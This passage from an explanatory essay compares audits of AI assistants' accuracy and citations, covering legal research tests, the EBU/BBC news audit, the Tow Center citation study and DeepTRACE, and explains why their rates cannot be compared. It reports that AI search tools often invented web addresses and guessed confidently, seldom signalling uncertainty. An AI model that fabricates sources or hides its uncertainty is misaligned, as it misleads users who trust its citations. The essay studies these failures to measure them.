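In a newer test, *VLAIR* (2025), the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). According to LLRX, accuracy was 80% for ChatGPT, 78% to 81% for the specialist tools and 69% for lawyers working without them. But ChatGPT had web search on, so the test compares different kinds of retrieval rather than retrieval with memory alone. It also left out the market leaders, according to *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

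In a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, which LLRX summarises, 127 law students completed legal tasks with and without AI. Their work contained about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI, a tool that uses retrieval, as it did without AI. Hallucinations increased with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval. This gives Dahn's argument some support, since the students may have caught errors before handing in their work. The two tools differ in more than retrieval, so the trial can't isolate its effect.

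### News answers from four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. They graded each answer on its accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context.

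In the audit, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Only the accuracy figure is close to a rate of false answers, because a correct answer with no source could count towards the other two.

Gemini raised the averages considerably. The EBU reported significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, and ASIS, an association for security professionals, reported sourcing problems in 72%. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems and 17% for sourcing problems, and Gemini accounted for more than half of all sourcing problems.

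An audit can reveal little about why an assistant gave a wrong answer. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from one of the participating broadcasters, reports that an assistant still named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over. The assistant may have retrieved an old article and repeated it accurately, or ignored a current article and answered from memory. The claim is false either way, but a retrieved source supports it only in the first case. The journalists could see only the answer and its citations.

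The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. ASIS reports that 51% of answers had significant problems in an earlier BBC study and 37% in the new one. The overall figure for the new study was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the BBC's part of the sample. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 results, which describe products that are now more than a year old.

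In a smaller test in 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four ordinary search engines. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that one question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. The comparison is useful because many people would otherwise use a search engine, but it covers only questions with a false premise.

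### Identifying a news article

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, on a narrower task. The tools had to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of randomly chosen news articles, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. Columbia Journalism Review published the study in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

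More than 60% of the AI search engines' answers were incorrect, and few indicated uncertainty, according to Fortune (2025). Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports that over half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken web addresses. Search engines also failed on articles from publishers that had formal agreements with the companies that run the engines.

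A model is unlikely to remember the exact address of a recent article, so this task depends almost entirely on search. When the search failed, the tools mostly guessed, much as Gemma did when it had too little text. The 60% therefore reflects failed searches combined with a tendency to guess rather than abstain, and it is weak evidence of how often these tools give false answers to ordinary questions about the news.

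### Whether a cited page supports the sentence

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it, an error that is harder to notice than a broken link and that occurred often in HalluHard. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit by researchers at Salesforce, looked for this kind of error in AI search engines and "deep research" products, which run many searches and write a long report.

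The audit splits an answer into statements and builds two tables, both with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources actually support it. Comparing the tables gives

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

Suppose an answer about Boland lists two sources, a biography that names Dublin and an article about her teaching career (an invented example):

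| Statement | Source it cites | Source that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Boland was born in Dublin | Article | Biography |
| She taught at a university | Article | Article |
| She was born in 1971 | Biography | None |

One citation in three is accurate, so citation accuracy is 33%. But the listed sources support two of the three statements, so only 33% of the statements are unsupported. A system can therefore find the right evidence but attach it to the wrong sentence.

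Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the tested systems, which included products from OpenAI, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft and Google. Large shares of statements had no support in any listed source. Deep research reports were less overconfident than ordinary AI search answers, but still contained many unsupported statements. The researchers used a language model to judge whether sources supported the statements, and checked its agreement with human raters.

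How strictly the judge treats partial support can change an audit's result more than the choice of product. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark rather than a product audit, tested three open models acting as research agents on unsolved biomedical questions. It examined 4,649 citations to papers that exist. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases and partly supported it in another 47%, so the citations are 37% or 84% accurate depending on whether partial support counts. The share of citations judged to point to the wrong paper also varied with the judge model, from 15.9% with one to 10.6% with another.

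Deep research products have extra steps in which a citation can go wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies systems in which several "researcher" agents each write a short note with its own numbered references, and a separate writer combines the notes into a report. Source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another, so a writer that mixes up the numbers will cite the wrong page for a true sentence. A researcher agent may also misread a page, and the writer may then repeat the mistake. Comparing the report with the notes would reveal the wrong number but not the misreading.

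Outside auditors usually see neither the notes nor the full set of retrieved pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that distinguishes the pages a system appears to visit from those it cites, and warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of retrieval. A statement that no cited page supports may still have come from a page the system read but didn't cite, so an audit of citations measures what the reader can verify rather than what the model had in its prompt.

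Automated audits can also be wrong. An audit of 50 survey papers on language models first reported that 17% of their citations had no matching reference. After a reader questioned the figure, the researchers checked again. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) traces every supposedly missing citation to a reference in the papers' source files. The audit software had caused the errors. Automated checks of thousands of links carry the same risk, although this audit did not test AI search.

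### Citations that nobody opens

Dahn's defence of legal tools assumes that users read the sources, but outside professional work, most people apparently don't. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A second article by Reeves, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports survey evidence that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. Citing a well-known brand can therefore make a false claim more convincing, even if the linked article doesn't support it.

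Some professionals also don't check AI output. LLRX reported nearly 1,000 documented cases by early 2026 in which lawyers or people representing themselves had submitted AI hallucinations to courts. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI without such errors, so this count can't be turned into a rate.

### Which rates cannot be compared

The percentages from these audits count different things:

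| Audit | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answers with a false statement or a citation that does not support a key claim | 17–33% |
| EBU and BBC | Answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| EBU and BBC | Answers with a major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Tow Center | Incorrect answers when identifying a news article | Over 60% |
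| *DeepTRACE* | Citations that do not support their statement | 20–60% |

Rates per answer and rates per claim are easy to confuse. If 5% of claims are wrong and an answer contains ten independent claims, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. OpenAI's figure of 4.5% incorrect claims in ChatGPT traffic therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT is more reliable than Lexis+ AI, a legal tool that hallucinates in 17% of answers. The 20% from the EBU and BBC isn't comparable with that 17% either, because the questions differ and Magesh and colleagues also count correct answers with unsuitable citations as hallucinations.

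Comparisons within one audit are safer because every product gets the same questions and graders. But with 202 questions, each rate has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference between products.

Only one audit in the table, by Magesh and colleagues, had a closed-book comparison. We can't tell from the 20% rate of major accuracy problems in news answers whether search helped or hurt, because nobody asked the same assistants the same questions with search turned off. Search probably helped with recent events but may have introduced some errors about older facts. Auditors could test this in assistants that let users turn search off, but they would have to run both versions before the company updates the product.
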